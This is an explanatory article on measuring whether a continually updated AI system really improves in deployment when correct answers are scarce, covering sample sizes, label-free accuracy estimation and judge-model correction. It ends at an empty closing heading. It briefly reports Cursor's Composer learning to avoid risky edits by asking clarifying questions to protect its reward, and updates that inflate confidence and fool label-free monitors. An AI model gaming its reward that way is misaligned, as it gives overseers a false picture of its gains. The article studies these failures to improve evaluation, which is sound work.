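# How to tell whether a learning AI system is improving in real use when correct answers are scarce or missing

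## What counts as improvement, and why the right answers are missing

A learning AI system keeps changing its behaviour with experience after deployment. Some systems are retrained, which changes the model's numerical weights, while others keep notes on past work and consult them without changing the weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for learning systems, distinguishes them from stateless systems, which respond to the present case alone. A learning system can also use the history of earlier cases and their results.

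A version is the system after a given update. Versions can follow one another quickly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can release a new version to those users every five hours. They concede that any new version may be worse than the last in unexpected ways, so the company tests each one before release.

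Such tests take place outside the operational environment, or field, which is the real setting with its own mix of cases, users and conditions. Military testers have long distinguished between testing inside and outside the field. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a review for the Air Force, contrasts developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specification, with operational testing, which measures whether typical personnel can accomplish a mission with it under realistic conditions. According to the review, a deployed model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise holds that controlled tests before release cannot account for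 the dynamics of real use.

Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome against which an evaluator scores a system's output. Given ground truth, improvement has a simple definition. Let *F* stand for the cases that the field actually presents, and let *s*(*V*, *x*) be the true score of version *V* on case *x*, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\,[\,s(V_{\text{new}}, x)\,] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\,[\,s(V_{\text{old}}, x)\,]$$

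or, in words, the average true score of the new version minus that of the old one, over field cases in the proportions in which they occur. The new version is an improvement if Δ is above zero. Success on puzzles that users seldom bring counts for little under this definition, and users' approval counts only so far as it matches the true score. An average does have a known weakness. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that it can mask decline in particular groups of patients, so Δ can be positive while some people get worse service than before.

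A score that climbs from month to month does not establish improvement, because the cases may have become easier. The formula controls for this by using the same cases in both terms. Asawa and colleagues run the same system on each case with and without its accumulated experience, then subtract the second score from the first. Whatever makes a case easy or hard for that system affects both scores and cancels out.

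### Three questions that need different evidence

An evaluator may want to know how good a version is, which of two versions is better, or whether a rare and serious failure has become rarer. People often confuse these questions, and a prediction model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a good example for distinguishing them. Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018 and a rebuilt version 2 in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts, while version 1 kept scoring the same patients without triggering any.

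Version 2 ranked patients by sepsis risk better than version 1 at every site. The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Version 1 reached between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site, and version 2 between 0.82 and 0.92. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the encounters version 2 flagged involved sepsis. The better ranking gives a hospital already using version 1 a reason to switch, but a hospital using neither still has to decide whether version 2 is worth the false alarms.

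Measuring how good a single version is requires a sample that represents real use and labels that are right on average. Comparing two versions requires less, because an error that affects both equally cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. For example, a grader who is too strict by the same amount with both versions will still rank them correctly.

Measuring changes in rare failures takes far more data. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard reading by two radiologists. The failure measured was the interval cancer, one that screening did not detect and that was found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio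 of 0.88, but the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.65 to 1.18. This ruled out a rise of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Even with more than a hundred thousand participants, the trial did not establish whether interval cancers had become rarer.

### Why ground truth is missing

Software engineers call the lack of a reliable source of right answers the oracle problem. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2023) notes that for a deployed neural network, the true label of an incoming case is generally unknown. Real use does provide some feedback, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) models two common forms. One is a single bit recording whether the task succeeded, as when a customer confirms that a problem is solved. The other is a full correction after a failure, as from an expert review. Both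 come after the work, and in practice only for some of it. Feedback is missing for the rest for five main reasons.

The most obvious reason right answers are missing is that judging work takes a lot of expert time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations, experienced practitioners compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

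Outcomes also arrive late. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participant in December 2022 and published its interval cancer rates in January 2026, because a missed cancer can take two years to become apparent. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud detection and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait between a decision and its label the blind period. A fraud detector that changed as often as Composer could go through 144 versions in 30 days, the shortest of these delays.

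A third gap is that only the chosen action has a result. Part of Composer's training reward came from the edits it made to users' code, so it could not be penalized for an edit it did not make. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The logs did not show how those edits would have turned out. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

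The system's action can also change the outcome itself. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt exactly those orders, so that the model helps to produce the label that proves it right. (Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level at all four sites, which makes a large effect less likely.)

Finally, experts disagree about what is correct. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored version 2 of the Epic model on 198,494 encounters under three established definitions of sepsis. The definitions yielded 5,832, 2,366 and 3,881 cases, and AUROCs of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.85, respectively. The model was the same each time, but its AUROC varied by 0.09, which is about as large as the gap between version 1 at its best site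 and version 2 at its best.

Individual judgment varies too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined a large set of physicians' verdicts on AI answers to health questions and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and divided over borderline ones. This makes the effect of small updates harder to track, because much of that effect is plausibly on borderline answers.

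### Confidence intervals and distribution shift

Nobody can score every case in the field, so evaluators have to estimate Δ from a sample, and the estimate varies from one sample to another. Suppose a version gets 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn cases right. Its accuracy in the field is probably near 90%, but another thousand cases might have given 89% or 91.5%. A confidence interval expresses that spread, and the usual 95% interval here runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%. The 95% means that if an evaluator drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

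The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels or a sample drawn from the wrong place. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's statistical guidance, separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is larger because it also accounts for which questions happened to be in the test, so two models can differ reliably on the fixed set without differing reliably on the population. A deployment decision concerns accuracy over the population of questions the system will receive in real use.

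Results from even a large field sample at one site may not apply at another. Wong and colleagues put version 2's AUROC at 0.81 to 0.83 at the University of Michigan and at 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Both intervals are narrow because each rests on tens of thousands of encounters, but neither would have predicted the other hospital's AUROC.

This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and those it now handles. The mix of cases may change, as when a hospital starts to take sicker patients. The cases may also look the same while the right answers change, as after a new tax rule. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's prediction tools did worse and less consistently in independent real-world studies than in the company's own figures.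 Shift is one likely reason, though probably not the only one. For Epic's first sepsis model, Wong and colleagues also point to poorly chosen outcome labels and the use of antibiotic orders as a predictor.

Guerriero and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and measured 86% accuracy before release. To create a shift, they then swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data, so that the images looked the same but the right answers had changed. True accuracy fell to 70%. An automatic checker built from the training data and the network's internal signals still estimated 87%. A second checker, which also used information from outside the model, in the form of rules about which digits each input form could contain, estimated 68%. The swap is artificial and the task is easy, but any check that draws only on what the system learned in training has the same weakness, because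 it has no information about later changes in the world.

Shift also makes comparisons across time unreliable. If the old version handled March's cases and the new one handled April's, the difference in their scores reflects both the update and any change in the cases between months. The National Academies therefore want a retrained model tested under the earlier conditions as well as the new ones.

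### How many cases a small gain takes

Take an old version with 90% accuracy and a new one whose true accuracy is 92%. To plan a test, the evaluator fixes two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means that, if the versions were in truth equal, the test would wrongly announce a difference one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that, if the gain is real, the test will detect it four times in five. The number of cases is then, in the form that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives it,

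$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the gain to detect, σ² is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores, and the two constants come from the normal curve for the chosen level and power.

If each version gets its own cases, the variances add. A right-or-wrong score with accuracy *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0900 for the old version and 0.0736 for the new, for a total of 0.1636. With δ = 0.02, the formula gives about 3,200 labelled cases per version, or 6,400 in all. Detecting a gain of one point instead of two would take about 13,500 per version.

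Now suppose both versions run on the same cases, and the new one fixes the old one's errors on 4% of them but makes new errors on 2%. The difference in score is +1 on 4% of cases, −1 on 2% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596. About 1,200 cases are now enough. Because one right answer can score both versions, the number of labels needed falls from 6,400 to 1,200.

The saving comes from the cases on which the versions differ. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, explains that in McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, a case that both versions get right or both get wrong gives no information about which is better. Of the 1,200 cases, the new version would fix about 48 and break about 24, and the comparison depends only on those 72. Cases where both versions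 give the same answer therefore need no labels for the comparison, although measuring either version's accuracy would still require them.

How much pairing reduces the number of cases needed depends on how often the versions disagree. Across 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but real cases come in groups, from the same user or ward. On another leaderboard, with about 12,000 questions, the test could not reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, that number rose to six.

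Published research often falls short of these numbers. In the video audit, comparisons on 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in the field report gains of 1 to 5 points. With 900 questions, the smallest detectable difference was still above 4 points, so a test of that size will often miss smaller gains even when they are real. Larger tests are hard to run because labeling takes so long. At GDPval's rate of more than an hour per comparison, one expert would need over 30 working weeks to judge 1,200 cases for a single update.

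### What can stand in for the right answers

Substitute evidence is easier or quicker to collect, but each kind needs an assumption to get from what it observes to Δ. For instance, *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) scores a model before and after learning against a stronger model's answers, and finds that this ranks the gains in the same order as true labels do. The method works as long as the stronger model's mistakes do not favour either version. For simulators, Jackson and colleagues find that the weak point is the user, because the person directing a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself.

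| Evidence | What it observes | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled field data | Real cases, with each version's outputs and its confidence in them | Confidence or agreement tracks correctness in the field as it did on labelled cases |
| Judge model | Another model's verdict on each output | The judge's errors do not favour one version |
| Simulator | What each version does, and what follows, in an artificial setting | The simulated surroundings, people included, react as real ones would |
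| Replayed or synthetic cases | The new version's output on recorded or invented cases | The cases match the field's mix, and users would have acted as they do in the recording or script |
| Logged outcomes | Real results of the old version's choices | The old version sometimes chose what the new one would, and the log holds whatever influenced both its choices and their results |
| Live comparison | Real results for users whom chance assigned to one version or the other | The quick measure stands for the result that matters, and neither group affects the other |

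## Estimating accuracy from unlabelled field data

When correct answers are missing, the evaluator still has the input and output of each field case, and often the model's confidence, which is the probability it attaches to its own answer. Label-free accuracy estimation tries to work out the model's accuracy in the field from these data. Most methods also need an older set of labelled cases, such as the pre-release test set, to establish how the data relate to whether answers are right or wrong.

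### Reweighting old labelled cases

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the evaluator can keep the old labelled cases and count each one according to how common its kind has become. This is importance weighting:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{field}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,s(V, x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{field}}(x)}{p_{\text{labelled}}(x)}$$

Here *s*(*V*, *x*) is again the true score of version *V* on case *x*, and the weight *w*(*x*) is the frequency of *x* in the field divided by its frequency in the labelled set. Suppose that 80% of the labelled cases are easy ones, which the system gets right 95% of the time, and 20% are hard ones, which it gets right 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 90%. If half of the field cases are hard, each easy case gets a weight of 0.625 and each hard case a weight of 2.5, and the estimate drops to 82.5%. (Off-policy evaluation applies the same idea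 to a system's actions instead of its inputs.)

Weighting works only under two conditions. First, every kind of field case must occur somewhere in the labelled set, because no weight can make up for a missing kind. Second, a given input must have the same chance of each right answer as before. A fault in the data pipeline can break the second condition. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, a failed database lookup recorded zero activity for a random half of users, although their behaviour had not changed. The paper compares weighting with optimal transport, which pairs each field case with an old labelled case and carries the old label over. The table gives the average error in the estimated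 F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model identified with the share of predicted leavers who did leave.

| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half of them | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method helped with one cause and did harm with the other, and when both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed would have been more accurate. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the known fault in the old labelled data, for instance by blanking the same fields at the same rate, and then weighting on the features that the fault did not affect. With missing-data faults in the subscriber data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points with this method, compared with 4.9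 for weighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. However, the faults were simulated, and in the main tests the method had full information about which ones had occurred. In a twelve-week illustration, it also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

### Confidence and the threshold method

A second family of methods estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where its confidence is 80%, it is right 80% of the time, and so on for other confidence levels. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the evaluator could estimate field accuracy by averaging the model's confidence over the field cases. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so evaluators use labelled data to correct for this. Temperature scaling divides the network's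 raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Evaluators choose the constant that makes average confidence match accuracy on the labelled data. A simpler correction, the difference of confidences, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the labelled set and subtracts it from average confidence in the field. If average confidence was 95% and accuracy 90% on the labelled set, an average confidence of 88% in the field gives an estimate of 83%.

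Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced a variant that has since become a standard baseline, average thresholded confidence. Let *c*(*x*) be the confidence on case *x*. The evaluator picks the threshold *t* at which the share of labelled cases above it equals the known accuracy, and then counts the share of the *m* field cases above the same threshold:

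$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c(x_i) > t] = A_{\text{labelled}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{field}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c(x'_j) > t]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If accuracy on 1,000 labelled cases is 90%, the evaluator sets the threshold so that 900 of them exceed it, perhaps at a confidence of 0.70. If only 780 of 1,000 field cases exceed 0.70, the estimated field accuracy is 78%.

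The system then trains on its own answers to those field cases and becomes more confident in them without changing any. Its accuracy is still 78%, but its confidence now exceeds 0.70 in 860 cases, so the estimate is 86%. The evaluator sees an eight-point gain, although the true Δ is zero.

Refitting the threshold for each version only partly helps. If the update had raised confidence by the same rule for every case, without changing their order, the new threshold would also rise and the estimate would return to 78%. But an update that learns from field cases can raise confidence mainly on those cases. The labelled cases then keep roughly their old confidence, so the threshold stays near 0.70 and the false gain remains.

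### A model that keeps updating itself

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in image classifiers that adjust their own weights after every batch of 64 unlabelled pictures. The classifiers faced 15 kinds of image corruption in turn. On a dataset with 100 classes, two of the six updating methods, TENT and EATA, broke down. TENT trains the model to make its predictions more certain, and its confidence rose as its accuracy fell. Even after temperature scaling, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 58 percentage points for TENT and 77 for EATA.

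Lee and colleagues also tested disagreement between models, which in theory can be used to estimate the error rate without labels. For example, say 80% of many independently trained models call a picture a cat and 20% call it a dog. If such votes are calibrated, pictures like this are cats 80% of the time, so a randomly chosen model is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Two randomly chosen models also agree with probability 68%, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

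For a learning system, the versions just before and just after an update are a poor choice for the two models. The new version inherits nearly all of the old one's weights, and with them its mistakes, so the two agree while both are wrong. The resulting estimates were off by 81 and 94 points for the methods that failed, and by at least 35 points for the four that worked.

AETTA gets its disagreement from a single version. It runs the model ten more times with random parts switched off and counts how often the answer changes. It then scales up the resulting error estimate when predictions crowd into a few classes, because the failing models did exactly that:

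$$\widehat{\text{error}} = \left(\frac{E}{E_{\max}}\right)^{-3} \times \text{disagreement rate}$$

*E* is the entropy of the average prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its answers over the classes, and *E*<sub>max</sub> is its maximum. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.9 points for TENT and 4.2 for EATA. On a harder dataset with 1,000 classes, the average error was 9.2 points across the six methods and 19 points for the worst method.

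Lee and colleagues used these estimates to decide when to reset the model to its original weights. Resetting whenever estimated accuracy dropped raised true accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across the six methods. But three methods that had been adapting well each lost 5 to 6 points because of needless resets.

A much older check, scoring each version on labelled pictures from the original training environment, caught the breakdowns surprisingly well. Its scores were within 11 points of field accuracy for TENT and within 2 for EATA. For the four methods that worked, it was off by 17 to 46 points because uncorrupted pictures are easier. Old labelled cases can therefore show that an update has ruined a model, even where they are a poor guide to a working model's accuracy.

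### Combining confidence with the spread of classes

AETTA's penalty for crowding belongs to a wider group of measures that combine confidence with dispersity, the spread of predictions over classes. A prominent one is the nuclear norm. The evaluator writes the predicted probabilities as a matrix *P* with a row for each of *n* cases and a column for each of *k* classes, adds up its singular values (numbers that describe how far the matrix extends in independent directions), and divides by the largest sum possible:

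$$\frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\cdot n}}$$

With two classes and many cases, a model that gives every answer with 100% confidence scores 1 if it splits its answers evenly between the classes and 0.71 if it always names the same class. Its average confidence would be 100% either way. A model that gives every case a 50:50 prediction scores 0.5.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 label-free measures in two tests. One test examined how closely each measure tracked a fixed image classifier's accuracy across many altered picture sets. A straight line fitted to the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89% for the threshold method and 86% for average confidence. An evaluator still needs labelled sets to fit that line, because the nuclear norm is not itself an estimate of accuracy.

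The other test is closer to choosing between versions. Deng and colleagues ranked pools of up to 270 models on a single unlabelled set and measured rank agreement, which is how well the label-free order matched the order by true accuracy (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). The nuclear norm averaged 0.88, the threshold method 0.76 and average confidence 0.66. The threshold method scored 0.94 on variants of ImageNet, a standard picture collection, but only 0.55 on a group of more realistic shifts. On one of these, the detection of tumours in tissue slides, it scored 0.11 and the nuclear norm 0.77.

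However, the pools mixed many architectures and training methods, and such different models are probably easier to rank than successive versions a point or two apart. Dispersity also has a weakness, because an even spread of classes counts as a good sign. In a test with artificially unbalanced classes, the nuclear norm and similar measures became unreliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common. Average confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable at every level of imbalance tested. Sepsis falls far below the 0.4 ratio, since at most 3% of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied were positive.

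### Why no method works for every shift

All these methods use old labelled cases, new inputs and the model's behaviour on those inputs. This information can be identical in two situations where the correct answers differ.

Suppose a clinic's system predicts flu whenever a patient has a fever. In the labelled data, half the patients had flu. 90% of the patients with flu had a fever, as did 30% of those without it, so the system was right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 84%.

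In the first world, the clinic has asked people without a fever to stay at home. The chance that a patient has flu, given a fever or no fever, is the same as before, so 75% of the predictions of flu and 87.5% of the predictions of no flu are right. Accuracy is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5%, or 77%. In the second world there is an outbreak, and 90% of patients now have flu. Fever is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it, so the system is still right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. Accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70%, or 88%. The inputs, outputs and confidences are the same in both worlds, yet accuracy has fallen in the first and risen in the second. Importance weighting gives an estimate of 77% in both, which is correct only in the first.

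Comparisons between versions are no more reliable. If an update makes the system predict flu for everybody, the new version is right for 65% of patients in the first world, which is worse than the old version, and 90% in the second, which is better. Without labels or some knowledge of why fevers became more common, we can't even tell whether Δ is positive or negative.

Garg and colleagues generalised this argument in 2022. They proved that, without restrictions on the kind of shift or the classifier, labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs are enough to determine accuracy only if they are also enough to determine how correct answers depend on inputs in the field. An evaluator who knew that dependence could build the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the original task in the new environment. Better algorithms or more unlabelled data cannot remove this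 limit, but outside knowledge can help, such as a notice that the clinic has changed its admission rules.

### Error sizes in recent tests

Medical imaging is a favourable setting because much of the shift there comes from a known source, such as a different scanner, protocol or hospital. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for medical imaging. MOVAL fits a separate temperature, gap or threshold for each predicted class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. A single correction for all classes can get the average right while making both errors worse. MOVAL then averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimators.

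Li and colleagues tested the method in 6,572 settings across six tasks. Many of the shifts were synthetic, but the tests also included skin lesion images from seven outside datasets and MRI scans from other machines and sites. In classification, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.1 points, against 4.9 for the best existing method. The error in estimated F1 was much larger, at 14.8 points against 20.6. For outlining organs and lesions in scans, the error in estimated F1 was 3.4 points in two dimensions and 7.7 in three.

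The researchers recommend MOVAL when the way images are acquired changes. It tolerates moderate changes in how common each class is, but they warn against relying on it when the patient population or the labelling standard changes. If the link between confidence and correctness may have changed, they advise labelling a small sample from the field and recalibrating on it.

Another approach is to learn from experience with other models. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a model's accuracy from how far its internal representations of new cases lie from those of its training cases. They trained the network on a pool of reference models with known accuracy on many shifted datasets. For a new model, they adjust only a short list of numbers that describes that model, again using labelled reference data, which takes a minute or two.

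For models outside the pool, the estimates were off by an average of 3.7 points on turning questions into database queries and 3.8 on classifying images. The threshold method and the difference of confidences were off by 16 to 18 points on the same tests. For commercial systems that return only text, such as GPT-5.1, a separate language encoder supplied the representations, and the error was 4.7 points. The error grew from 3.1 to 7.5 points when fewer than a quarter of the tested architectures had a counterpart in the pool, so the method depends on having relevant precedents. A learning system's own earlier versions would be an obvious source of precedents if someone has labelled their results, but Pham and colleagues did not try this.

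An accuracy estimate that is off by 3 or 4 points can still show that a system has deteriorated badly in a new hospital, but that error is larger than the two-point gain from 90% to 92% that a routine update might bring. Equal errors in the two versions' estimates would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, but learning can change the relation between confidence and correctness, as it did with TENT. Leest and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to continually retrained models, and the tests by Deng, Li and Pham used fixed models. Lee and colleagues followed a model through its own updates, but they measured the error in each accuracy estimate, not in the estimated change from one version to the next.

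## Correcting cheap judgments with a small set of true labels

Label-free estimates can be several points off, and unlabelled data cannot reveal by how much. A small number of true labels from the field can. Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines such labels with a large number of cheap verdicts. A judge model scores many outputs, and experts score a small random sample of the same kind. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on that sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall score. (The same correction works for results from robot simulators.)

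Among other biases, judge models tend to favour their own outputs, longer answers and answers that contain lists, regardless of quality, and their verdict can depend on which answer comes first. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers it infeasible to list and correct all such biases one by one. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need a list because it measures the net effect of the biases.

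### How the correction works

Let *s* be the experts' score for an output, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let *s̃* be the judge's. The judge alone scores *N* outputs, and the judge and the experts both score another *n*. The estimated true pass rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\tilde{s}_i - s_i)$$

The first term is the judge's pass rate and the second is its average bias. If the experts' cases are a random draw from the same population as the judge's, the estimate matches, on average, the pass rate the experts would give, however biased the judge is. Any error the experts share stays in the estimate.

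Suppose the judge passes 88% of 10,000 outputs. On another 200, which experts also score, the verdicts are as follows.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 161 | 19 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 17 |

The judge passed 180 of these 200 outputs, or 90%, and the experts passed 164, or 82%. The judge is 8 points too lenient, so the corrected estimate is 80%. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s}-s)}{n}$$

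With 10,000 judged outputs, the first term is tiny. For pass-or-fail scores, Var(*s̃* − *s*) equals the share of cases on which the judge and experts disagree, minus the square of the bias (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). Here that is 0.11 − 0.08², or about 0.104. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is 2.3 points. The 200 expert labels alone would give 82% with a standard error of 2.7 points.

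With a poor judge, the subtraction can add more noise than it removes. The tuned version of the estimator avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{s}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{\tilde{s}}_N - \bar{\tilde{s}}_n)$$

The bars stand for averages over the *n* or the *N* outputs. A weight of 0 uses the labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. In the example, the judge passed 90% of the labelled outputs but 88% of the others, so the labelled outputs were probably slightly better than average. The estimator lowers the experts' 82% to allow for this. The best weight is about 0.73, which gives 80.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

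The best weight follows from the variance, which is a quadratic in λ:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(s) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde{s}) + \lambda^2\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})\right]$$

It is smallest at λ = Cov(*s*, *s̃*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*s̃*)]. If *N* is much larger than *n*, putting this value back into the formula leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}_{\lambda}) \approx \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}$$

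where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. The labels alone have variance Var(*s*)/*n*, so each label now does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. The correlation in the example is about 0.6, which makes the factor 1.56, and the 200 labels are worth about 310. More verdicts from the same judge cannot push the factor any higher. Dorner and colleagues also proved that, for pass-or-fail scores on randomly drawn cases, no other unbiased method that uses only those scores does better.

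### The factor-two limit

The maximum correlation depends on whether the judge is better at judging than the system is at its task. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, the squared correlation is at most one half. Such a judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the judge's verdicts are also right in 900. At best, the judge catches all 100 failures and its 100 errors are all false alarms. Half of its alarms are then false, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is 0.44, and 100 labels with the judge give an estimate as precise as 180 labels without it. If the judge also misses some failures, the benefit is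 smaller.

A more accurate judge raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four instead of two. A judge can be this much better than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, but this is less likely if the model keeps improving while the judge stays the same.

Measured factors are usually well below the ceiling. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which the correction could multiply the effective number of labels on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised it slightly. In the earlier studies they review, the correction rarely increased the effective number of labels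 by more than 50%.

### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Without correction, a judge can rank two versions in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. Suppose the task is to answer yes or no, and the judge passes any answer that matches its own. The judge is right in 80 of 100 cases. The old version gets those 80 right and another 5, for a true score of 85. In the other 15 cases, the old version and the judge are both wrong, and they agree because there is only one wrong answer. The judge therefore passes 95 of the old version's answers.

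The new version corrects 5 of the remaining mistakes, which raises its true score to 90. The judge disagrees with those 5 corrections, so the number of answers it passes falls by 5, also to 90. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for questions with two possible answers, the judge exactly reverses the true ranking of the versions if every version is right wherever the judge is right. Real models do not meet this condition exactly, but the effect still appears. When Llama 3 70B, which answered 79% of MMLU questions correctly, judged the ten leading models of mid-2024, their order changed considerably.

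A learning system could improve beyond its judge's ability to assess it. While the system corrects mistakes that the judge can detect, its judged score rises with its true score. But once it mostly corrects mistakes that the judge also makes, its judged score may fall even though its true score is still rising.

A judge model can rank two versions of a system in the wrong order even when it has a high rate of agreement with experts, which people often cite to defend using one. If it agrees with experts in 90% of cases for each version, it can score one up to 10 points too high and the other up to 10 points too low. The correct order is therefore guaranteed only if the true scores differ by more than 20 points. Guaranteeing it for a two-point gain would require more than 99% agreement for both versions.

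A judge that usually agrees with the true labels may not reduce the number of them needed either. If a system is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its outputs at random, the judge's verdicts will match the true labels in about 90% of cases. The judge has no bias on average, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so using them does not reduce the number of true labels needed.

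### New versions need new labels

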